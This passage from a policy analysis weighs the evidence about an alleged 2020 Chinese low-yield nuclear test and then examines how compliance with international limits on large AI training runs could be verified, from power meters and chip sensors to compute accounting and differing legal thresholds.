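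Even a clear finding that the 2020 event was an explosion would not show that it was nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, says in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have produced the shaking. Radioactive gases or particles would be better evidence of a nuclear explosion, but Osugi notes that nobody had announced finding any. American officials may hold secret evidence, such as intercepted messages, but by late February they had not revealed whether they did, and outsiders cannot judge its strength.

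### How large the explosion might have been

If the event was an explosion, analysts can estimate its yield from its magnitude. For Soviet tests in hard rock near Semipalatinsk, Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine used this relation in 1992:

**magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)**

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives the State Department's estimate as 10 tonnes. If the magnitude is off by 0.3 in either direction, the yield could be anywhere from 2 to 14 tonnes. The relation between magnitude and yield also comes from much larger explosions in a different place, so it gives only a rough estimate for such a small one.

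These figures apply only if the explosive was in close contact with the rock. In a large cavity, the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls and pushes on them with less force, so less of its energy goes into seismic waves. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The real yield could then have been between about 40 and 540 tonnes. Without knowing whether there was a cavity, analysts can only say that an explosion of this magnitude released between about 2 and 540 tonnes.

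SWP argues that decoupling makes a nuclear test more likely. It multiplies the State Department's 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 and reasons that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tonnes would be too large for the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. But the larger yield assumes that the explosion was decoupled, which is part of what Washington has to prove. Without a cavity, the same signal fits a chemical explosion of about 10 tonnes.

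SWP bases a separate argument for decoupling on the 12-second gap between the two events. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that soon collapses and produces a second signal. Such a collapse would explain the two events, but earthquakes can also come in pairs, as *Science* points out.

The published locations do not support the collapse theory. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. An explosion and the collapse of its own cavity would happen in the same place. The coordinates do not rule the theory out, though, since NORSAR warned that the location was uncertain, and errors of tens of kilometres could account for the distance. But errors that large would also leave SWP without a good reason for placing the event directly beneath the test site.

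Satellite images have not helped much either. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found nothing in images of one tunnel that supported or disproved the allegation. A test could have left no sign visible from above, or China could have conducted it elsewhere on the large site.

### Searching the records again

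Kitov looks for small events that the monitoring organisation's routine processing missed. The usual method detects a sudden rise in ground motion above the background noise. *Waveform cross-correlation* instead compares the recording with the waves from a known earlier event, called a master event. Two events close together send waves through nearly the same rock and can leave similar traces, so a computer can sometimes recognise the second even when it is too weak to stand out from the noise. Kitov writes that the method can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten.

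He used 76 master events to search recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020, covering an area roughly 750 kilometres across that included Lop Nor. A program grouped matching signals from different stations when their arrival times fitted a single source. It found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The reviewed catalogue listed only one event for all three days, at 10:38 on 22 June. Kitov considers it too strong for anyone to mistake for a potential test. CSIS found what is evidently the same event in US Geological Survey records and thought it too far from the test site to be related.

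Twenty of Kitov's 30 events fell within the same nine hours of the day, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly. He takes this as a hint that most came from open-pit mines and other industry, where blasting tends to happen during working hours. No analyst has reviewed the events, so some may be false detections. Kitov does not discuss the 09:18 signals, and his results do not identify a nuclear test.

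They do show that small seismic events are common in this region. If 12 a day is typical, an investigator who looked for one on a particular day would almost certainly find it. But if an intelligence source had independently named 09:18 as the time of a test, the June signals would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of an unrelated event in that minute would be less than 1 per cent. Washington could therefore strengthen its public case considerably by showing that other evidence had led it to the time and place before anyone looked at the seismic record.

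### What the treaty bans

The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Jeffrey Lewis pointed out to NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the treaty does not define an explosion. The word clearly covers a blast that destroys a city, but it is less clear whether it covers experiments at weapons laboratories in which plutonium releases much less energy.

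When a plutonium atom splits, it releases energy and neutrons, which can split other atoms. The material is *subcritical* if each split causes fewer than one more on average, so that the chain reaction dies out, and *supercritical* if each causes more than one, so that the reaction grows. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, a chain that starts with one split will have about 10 in total. With an average of 1.1, the hundredth generation alone will have nearly 14,000, and the number will keep growing until the material blows itself apart.

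In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to SWP, the United States has conducted 34 since 1992, each releasing nuclear energy equivalent to roughly 0.1 milligrams of TNT. In a *hydronuclear* experiment, the material does become supercritical for an instant. The chemical explosive may still release more energy than the plutonium, so a distant seismometer could record much the same signal from either experiment.

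The United States interprets the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which allows subcritical experiments and prohibits supercritical ones, in which the chain reaction sustains itself, however little energy they release. The name is slightly misleading, since even a permitted experiment releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy, but the boundary is precise. It is unclear whether every signatory agreed to it.

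Governments have not always drawn it there. The United States conducted hydronuclear experiments near Los Alamos during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, after scientists began to worry that an accident could set off one of its warheads. The politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money says that President Eisenhower had to approve them because of the moratorium and that the Soviet Union objected when it found out.

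When negotiations on the present treaty began in 1994, the nuclear powers disagreed about which small tests it should allow, and discussed limits ranging from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to hundreds of tonnes. France and the United States came out for a ban on tests of any size in August 1995, and Britain and Russia later accepted this. China wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions but dropped the demand in June 1996. The negotiators chose not to define an explosion in the text. In its 1997 analysis for the Senate, the Clinton administration explained that a technical definition had seemed unnecessary and would probably have caused problems.

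Critics think this left a loophole. In 2009, some members of a commission that Congress set up to review American nuclear strategy argued that the missing definition let countries interpret the ban differently. The United States has also accused Russia of supercritical tests, an accusation DiNanno repeated in Geneva. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* warns that "zero yield" and "very low yield" can be hard to distinguish in borderline cases, and that a state can call an activity an experiment instead of a test.

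The public record nevertheless supports the American reading. Liang writes that the negotiating parties all understood the treaty to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical reaction, and Russian officials told their parliament in 2000 that it prohibited hydronuclear tests. A private Chinese reservation from the 1990s could weaken this reading, but no such document is public. China denies carrying out the alleged test and has not publicly argued that the treaty allows small supercritical tests.

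DiNanno claims that the Chinese military hid its tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If Washington has a Chinese document saying so, it could be as useful as Katayev's note on the Krasnoyarsk radar, because it would show what Chinese officials thought the rule meant. Secrecy alone would be much weaker evidence, as it was in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

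There is also some doubt about which obligation applied to China in 2020. The treaty is not yet in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, have not done so. A signatory still has a duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect. A nuclear explosion with a yield of hundreds of tonnes would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but lawyers could argue about whether an experiment that released less energy than a firework would breach it.

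### Which of these doubts could be removed

| Question about the 2020 event | Better seismology | On-site inspection | Agreed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it an explosion? | Probably | Possibly | No |
| Was it nuclear? | No | Yes, if traces remain | No |
| Did the chain reaction sustain itself? | No | Yes for tonnes of nuclear yield; perhaps not near the boundary | No |
| Does the treaty ban such an experiment? | No | No | Yes |

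Most of the doubt about the 2020 event is detection ambiguity. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it was an earthquake, 35 per cent that it was a chemical explosion or subcritical experiment, 10 per cent that it was a barely supercritical experiment, and 25 per cent that it was a nuclear explosion of several tonnes or more. Suppose also that a well-informed court would be 80 per cent likely to find that the treaty bans barely supercritical experiments, and certain to find that it bans the larger explosion. The probability that the event was prohibited is then 25 per cent plus 80 per cent of 10 per cent, or 33 per cent.

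If the signatories agreed on the zero-yield definition, this figure would rise only to 35 per cent. Proof that the event was an explosion would raise it to 47 per cent, and proof that it was an earthquake would reduce it to zero. The remaining doubt would be entirely about the rule only if investigators established that the event was a barely supercritical experiment.

China may already have the data to answer the seismic question. The geophysicist Paul Richards told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from their own large network, which is mostly closed to outsiders. With recordings from stations closer to the event and on several sides of it, seismologists could locate it much more accurately and compare the waves that traveled in different directions. Beijing could choose to share only the recordings that suited it, but outside seismologists could check them against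 the signal from Makanchi.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The explosion in a tunnel imitated a decoupled nuclear test, the technique Washington says China used (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Because the experimenters know what they detonated and where, they can measure how much the cavity weakened the waves and check whether the usual comparison of wave types still works.

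Such measurements could narrow the range of possible yields and help analysts recognise a decoupled explosion. The results may not transfer directly to Lop Nor, since different rock can change a signal, as American seismologists learned when they estimated the size of Soviet tests. The experiment also cannot recover shear waves that were too weak for Makanchi to record in 2020. Even a perfect understanding of decoupled explosions would not let analysts tell whether a given wave came from a chemical or a nuclear blast, because the two can push on the rock in much the same way.

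On-site inspectors could look for evidence that the event was nuclear, but the treaty provides for inspections only after it enters into force. Two of the radioactive gases they would look for, xenon-133 and argon-37, have half-lives of about five days and 35 days, so none of either gas from June 2020 would be detectable now. About 86 per cent of any caesium-137 would remain, but it would probably be deep underground, and inspectors would have to drill in the right place to find it.

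Inspectors might struggle to find that place. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and allows no two points in it to be more than 50 kilometres apart. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events would not both fit in one such area. Better seismic data would therefore make an inspection more useful, even though seismology alone could not show that the event was nuclear.

If inspectors did find the site, they could easily distinguish an explosion of several tonnes from a subcritical experiment. Ten tonnes is 100 billion times the 0.1 milligrams that SWP gives for a subcritical experiment, and the amount of nuclear debris would differ on a similar scale. For an experiment close to criticality, the amount of debris might not show whether the chain reaction had sustained itself. Measurements taken beside the device during the experiment could show this, as could the laboratory's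 records.

An agreed definition would be most useful for future experiments near that boundary. Governments would know which ones were lawful, and none could defend a supercritical test by arguing that its yield was too small to count. They would still need a way to check compliance, which distant seismometers could not provide. The Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, where the United States conducts its subcritical experiments, but SWP reports that China and Russia declined.

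## What the verification methods proposed for AI can establish

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not the country responsible has agreed to monitoring. Training a large AI model is much harder to notice from a distance. It happens inside a data centre, where thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The same chips can run a finished model to answer people's questions (*inference*). From outside the building, training and inference look much the same.

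Several proposals for AI agreements would restrict large-scale training, often through a *compute threshold*, a rule that applies when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model passes a set figure. For example, an American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a limit on large training runs as one of three example goals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that monitors have to check both that operators' declared uses of chips are accurate and that nobody is using chips for anything undeclared.

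### Buildings and electricity

Satellites are best at showing what is outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses ordinary optical images to examine two large sites. In images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, an analyst can usually pick out the main halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment.

Khazna, the developer of a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the frame did not appear to be nearing completion until August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The images could show how much had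 been built, but not what Khazna meant by a phrase it had not defined.

The other site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has about 200,000 chips. By April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI's permits allowed only 15, according to the study. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within the limit of 15 set by a new permit. Compliance was easy to check because the permit limited the number of turbines, which are large enough to count from overhead.

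Chips are indoors, so analysts have to estimate their number from the equipment that serves them. The research organisation Epoch AI counts cooling units and calculates how much heat they could remove. For Colossus this gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity is 300 megawatts. The range is wide partly because analysts cannot see how fast the cooling fans are turning.

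A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips needs roughly 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. At that ratio, 200 to 500 megawatts would supply between 154,000 and 385,000 chips. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a huge site from a modest one, but too wide to show whether a site exceeds a limit of, say, 250,000 chips.

A site's computing capacity limits how much training it could do. If each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical peak, then 100,000 of them would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Someone who saw a 130-megawatt site run at full power for a month would know that it could have crossed that threshold. But the site might have used about as much electricity answering users' questions or training many small models.

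Infrared images could show whether a supposedly idle site was busy by detecting heat from its buildings. The satellite company SatVu launched an infrared satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026, but the Federation of American Scientists still lists infrared monitoring of data centres as future research. Like electricity use, heat would not show what the chips were calculating, because they warm up during any calculation.

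A power meter on the cable into a site can show signs of large-scale training as well as total consumption. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Inference is usually less regular because users' requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. They tested it on simulated power data from a site that mainly ran either training or inference. From five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

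A false alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day at a compliant site, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings from a whole day, which cut false alarms to roughly one per thousand days of compliant operation. They tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

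These figures come from a model of a data centre, and measurements at a real site may be less favourable. The software also detects only the rhythm, and inference in large, regular batches or software unrelated to AI can produce a similar pattern. An alarm would be a good reason to ask the operator what was running, but it would not establish a violation.

### Counting chips and questioning people

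Meters are no help at a site that nobody knows about, and satellites are little help in finding one, because many data centres look like other industrial buildings and small ones can fit inside existing offices. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrow, so inspectors could record the chips at the factory, count them again in data centres and install cameras to show that none had left. Inspectors could start immediately if governments gave them access.

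A chip might also report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. This would spare operators a visit, but it depends on a secret key inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection before governments could rely on the method.

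An inventory of declared chips shows the most that their owner could do with them. It does not show what any chip is doing, and it leaves out chips that smugglers moved or that inspectors missed in the first count. A developer can also spread one training run across several sites connected by a network. Scher and Thiergart think monitors may therefore have to cover fairly small data centres, perhaps with only a few thousand chips.

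Staff may know things that no instrument records, such as why a company built a cluster or what it plans to do next. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protected whistleblower channels, and point out that neither needs complex new technology. They also rely on national intelligence agencies. How well whistleblowing works would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

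If each person who knew of a secret training run had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others, the probability of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government that chose its staff for loyalty could lower both figures. Witnesses can also be wrong or malicious, so inspectors would still need other evidence to check their reports.

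### Recognising training on a single chip

In 2026 several researchers measured how well software could recognise what a chip was doing. Most AI chips already record their own power use, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Before they strengthened the software against attempts to disguise training, it recognised 98.9 per cent of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. An alarm was therefore about 32 times as likely during a training run as during other work, a figure known as the likelihood ratio.

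Even so, if only 100 of 10,000 chips were secretly used for training, the software would flag 99 of them along with 303 compliant chips, so about three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

Disguised training was harder to recognise, and accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent against the most difficult disguises. If the prior probability of secret training is 20 per cent, the absence of an alert would lower it to 0.3 per cent for undisguised training, but only to 13 per cent for training that the software would detect 43 per cent of the time.

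The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs secure hardware to stop anyone falsifying them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by measuring the current in a chip's power cables with an external probe. From five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

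They then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after training it on examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, but between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule written with the fourth disguise in mind raised detection of that disguise to at least 98 per cent. This is encouraging, but a state would not normally show the verifier its disguise in advance. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the same model.

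Software can also look for departures from permitted work, which requires no examples of forbidden work or of ways to disguise it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) discusses such a check, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of it on an H200 chip. The monitor compared the chip's current with earlier recordings of the work its operator had declared. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

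At one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 an hour. But a single alarm is too little evidence for a good estimate, because it is statistically compatible with true rates from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. A verifier might respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but Kimpson's experiment used only one chip and could not test this.

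The monitor also depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm sounded almost continuously while the chip was idle, so a verifier would quickly have noticed the mistake. Other faulty recordings made the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. A verifier can test the monitor with work known to be training, but this exposes only some of these failures.

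Even a perfect comparison would flag harmless departures from the declaration along with dangerous ones. If engineers tried out harmless but undeclared scientific software, the monitor might correctly show that the chip was doing something different, but the parties would still have to decide whether this broke the agreement.

### Signed records and repeated calculations

To enforce a compute threshold, the verifier must recognise training and also know how much of it took place. Under *compute accounting*, the operator keeps a register of what every chip did and the verifier checks the entries. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip time is too little to have allowed a violation.

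A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirmed 97 per cent of the register, about 2.2 million chip-hours a month would remain unexplained, and an operator using only those hours would need 32 months to reach the threshold.

A chip with a secret key could attach a digital signature to each entry, and anyone with the matching public key could check that the entry came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since. The entry could still be false if someone tampered with the chip before it signed. Baker and colleagues think that such built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but they warn of severe security problems, including chips from suppliers that one side does not trust.

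Some of the necessary security features are already common, but *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI training, notes that AI work on trusted hardware is still vulnerable to some attacks. As an alternative, Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks what is in its memory. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

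A verifier can also check a register by repeating some of the calculations, ideally in a data centre that both sides trust to keep the model and its data secret. Building such a centre would be difficult politically as well as technically. The verifier would not have to repeat every calculation. If 1 per cent of the entries were false and the verifier repeated the calculations for 300 chosen at random, the chance of including at least one false entry would be 95 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent were false, the chance would be 26 per cent.

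Even a correct computation may not match exactly when an auditor repeats it, which makes it hard to decide whether the results agree (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026). Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

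Whole training runs vary much more. According to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points produce different and equally valid models. A short stretch of a run can be reproduced, apart from rounding differences, if the operator has committed to a starting point and an order for the data. The verifier must still choose how large a difference to accept, as with any alarm threshold.

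Repeating the declared work does not show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the declared total with the amount of computation that sensors such as power meters imply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a comparison could miss, even with a perfect meter. The difficulty is that operations do not all use the same amount of energy:

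**largest hidden computation = spare energy ÷ least energy a hidden operation could use**

The spare energy is the difference between the most and the least energy that the declared work and the chip's overhead could have used. If an operator declares 40 operations that use between 1 and 2 units each, the declared work could use as much as 80 units or as little as 40, which would leave 40 units for hidden operations. If those use half a unit each, the operator could run 80 of them, provided they fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. A more accurate meter would not reveal the hidden work, because the declared work alone could also have used 80 units.

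Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate that a power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times a chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the calculation measures capacity in the declared kind of operation, and a chip can perform some simpler kinds faster. In a demonstration, they hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity.

The worst case overstates how much work could be hidden because it includes operations that use very little power but compute nothing useful. If the verifier repeats the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, the limit on hidden work falls to 0.34 of the chip's peak. However, no verifier can yet observe the clock reliably, and without that information the limit stays near 1. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, it falls to 0.059. If that figure held for a site with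 a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s, hidden work would take more than six months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Uncertainty about how many operations the chips performed is detection ambiguity, because an observer with all the facts would know the number. A perfect power meter would not remove this ambiguity. The verifier needs another kind of evidence, such as clock readings or repeated calculations.

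### How far the tests support the proposals

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Of the three technical layers, one uses security features in the chips, one intercepts data passing between chips, and one combines physical sensors with repeated calculations. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a failure in one would not ruin the whole system. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

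Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access, often proposing inspectors where a technical method is not ready. Inspections make an early agreement technically easier but politically harder. They expect that it would be difficult to tell from a chip's power use what kind of work it is doing if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it, although temporary access to the operator's code might make this feasible.

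The 2026 experiments are more encouraging than that forecast, especially for undisguised training. But they used single chips, computers with a few chips, or simulated sites, and the same researchers usually designed both the disguises and the detectors. A state with a large budget and years to prepare might hide training better than the researchers did. The experiments are good evidence that the physical signals exist, but much weaker evidence that a verifier could rely on them against such a state.

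Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a large training run must exchange a great deal of data, while chips answering questions in text need much less communication outside their group. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and one narrow external connection could serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would check the physical connections without seeing the operator's code. They would not need to know whether the owner secretly intended to train a large model later, because the owner would have to change those connections first.

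### Why better monitoring may lead to less access

Most of the close methods require the consent of operators and governments, who may have good reasons to refuse. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. According to Daley's summary of their argument in *Proving the Negative* (2026), a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

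In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

Someone checking a compute threshold might also learn how many chips a country could mobilise, which sites did military work and how a company organised its training. This conflict between verification and secrecy arises even with a sensor clamped to one cable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models and some of their internal numbers. A sensor installed to verify compliance might therefore help a rival copy the model.

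Daley argues that better analysis can make the conflict worse. Software that finds a prohibited training run in a set of records may also find a company's research schedule or a country's chip shortages. The monitored government also has to consider what a rival could extract from stored records with future software. If it responds by supplying less data, the other side becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which can leave less room for agreement.

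Whether this happens depends on how the verifier's needs and the operator's fears change together. For example, a verifier might need power readings every second, which the operator agrees to supply, until new software lets the verifier manage with hourly totals. If hourly totals are harmless, an agreement becomes easier. If they now reveal the operator's research schedule, and the operator will supply only weekly totals, the deal fails even though the verifier needs less data than before. Daley gives good reasons to expect both effects but measures neither, so the argument does not show which is usually larger.

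### Disclosing only the result

Operators might accept closer monitoring if it revealed only whether they had complied. Daley calls this *filterability*, which requires that the parties can separate the compliance result from other information and that the monitored side can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed.

Coarser sensors are a simple way to collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their software lost little accuracy when they reduced the number of readings by a factor of 256, and Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second at the site meter. A verifier could therefore install equipment that never records finer detail. These experiments did not measure what secrets remained in the coarser readings, which a cautious government would want to know before agreeing.

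Cryptography can give a more precise guarantee. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, an operator could prove that a recorded training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations without disclosing the model, its data or the exact total. But according to *OVIG*, current proof systems require a lot of computation and are difficult to use for large models.

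*Confidential computing* relies on protected hardware instead. A chip runs an agreed program in a sealed environment and releases only what the program allows. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes commercial services that already use this technology to protect users' inputs during inference. It also cites an OpenAI system that reviews material automatically and releases only predefined safety signals. An arms control version would be harder to secure, because the monitored state might control the hardware and have strong reasons to attack it.

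Even a yes-or-no answer leaks information, though at most one bit. Daily answers over a year can leak up to 365 bits, and their timing might reveal when a company starts and finishes its largest projects. Daley reports that recent work measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks. That work did not show that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state.

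A proof also covers only the computations that the operator submits, so detecting an undeclared data centre would still require chip inventories, inspections and intelligence. But the case for minimal disclosure is strong where the main obstacle is a commercial or military secret at a known site, because the alternative may be no access at all.

The parties must also turn the rule into an exact statement before anyone can prove compliance with it. They could do this for a limit on operations once they agreed what to count. A requirement that a model be "safe" would also need someone's judgment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers checks that depend on an outside judgment or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, and cites earlier work showing that quick verification of such claims has limits even without secrecy. A proof could establish that a model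 had passed an agreed test without establishing that passing it was what the parties meant by "safe".

### What each method can settle

Several of these methods could track a training run in progress. Signed records might show that a developer had used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier could then ask about the developer's plans before the run reached 10²⁶. The records would not show whether the developer would stop, particularly if it had not decided. Daley favours checks during training because discovering a prohibited run after its owner has trained and copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning.

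| Method | Does it reduce detection ambiguity? | Does it settle what a rule means? | Does it fix an undetermined event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Yes for buildings and outdoor equipment; very little for the work inside | No | No, but they can show how far construction has gone |
| Site power meter | Partly; it indicates capacity and can detect the rhythm of large training runs | No | No, but it can show that a run may be under way |
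| Chip inventories and inspections | Yes for the number and location of known chips | No | No, but they limit what the owner could do |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Sometimes, including for secret plans | No, but they may reveal how officials understood the rule | No, but they may show that nobody has decided |
| Sensors on individual chips | Yes for the type of work, less reliably if the operator disguises it | No; the parties must first define permitted work | No |
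| Signed chip records | Yes, if the chip and its key are secure | No | No, but they can show how much computation has taken place |
| Repeating sampled calculations | Yes for declared work | No | No |
| Restricted connections between chips | A little; inspectors can check the connections | No | Partly; they rule out some future uses unless the owner changes the connections |
| Zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing | Yes for the computations they cover | No; they need an exact rule first | No |

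## AI commitments whose terms are not settled

Even with a perfect record of every calculation on every chip, a verifier could not total the operations behind an AI model until someone decided which ones to include. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have made different decisions about this. The terms are even less settled in two political commitments from the autumn of 2026, an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents about military AI and an accord between the White House and six technology companies.

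### Which operations count

Developers make a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, or *token*, in a large collection of documents. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems, a person or program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers may also have one model write *synthetic data*, which they use to train another.

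The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations without specifying how to add up the operations used in different stages of model development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number with a partial counting rule. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but the definition does not mention synthetic data.

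The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An explanatory recital counts computation used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Reinforcement learning is not listed but plainly fits the description. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission set out ways to estimate the total and accepted estimates accurate to within 30 per cent.

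The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, priced at market rates for the "final training run". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and guidelines | New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
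|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million |
| Fine-tuning | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | Included | Included by description | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Models built from other models | "Material modifications" included | Modifier takes on a provider's duties above one-third of the original computation | Separate $5 million test for smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs |

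The last row matters when one firm modifies another's model. If the first firm trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it, and the second fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the modified model has taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in all. A lawyer could argue that it is a frontier model in California, because the total includes both the original run and later modifications. Another could reply that the second firm should not have to count a run it did not perform.

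The Commission's one-third test is a rule of thumb for deciding who is responsible. The second firm used only 22 per cent as much computation as the original training, so it would not become a provider. If two more firms each added 2 × 10²⁵ operations in turn, neither would reach a third either, although the model would by then have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

### One model with four totals

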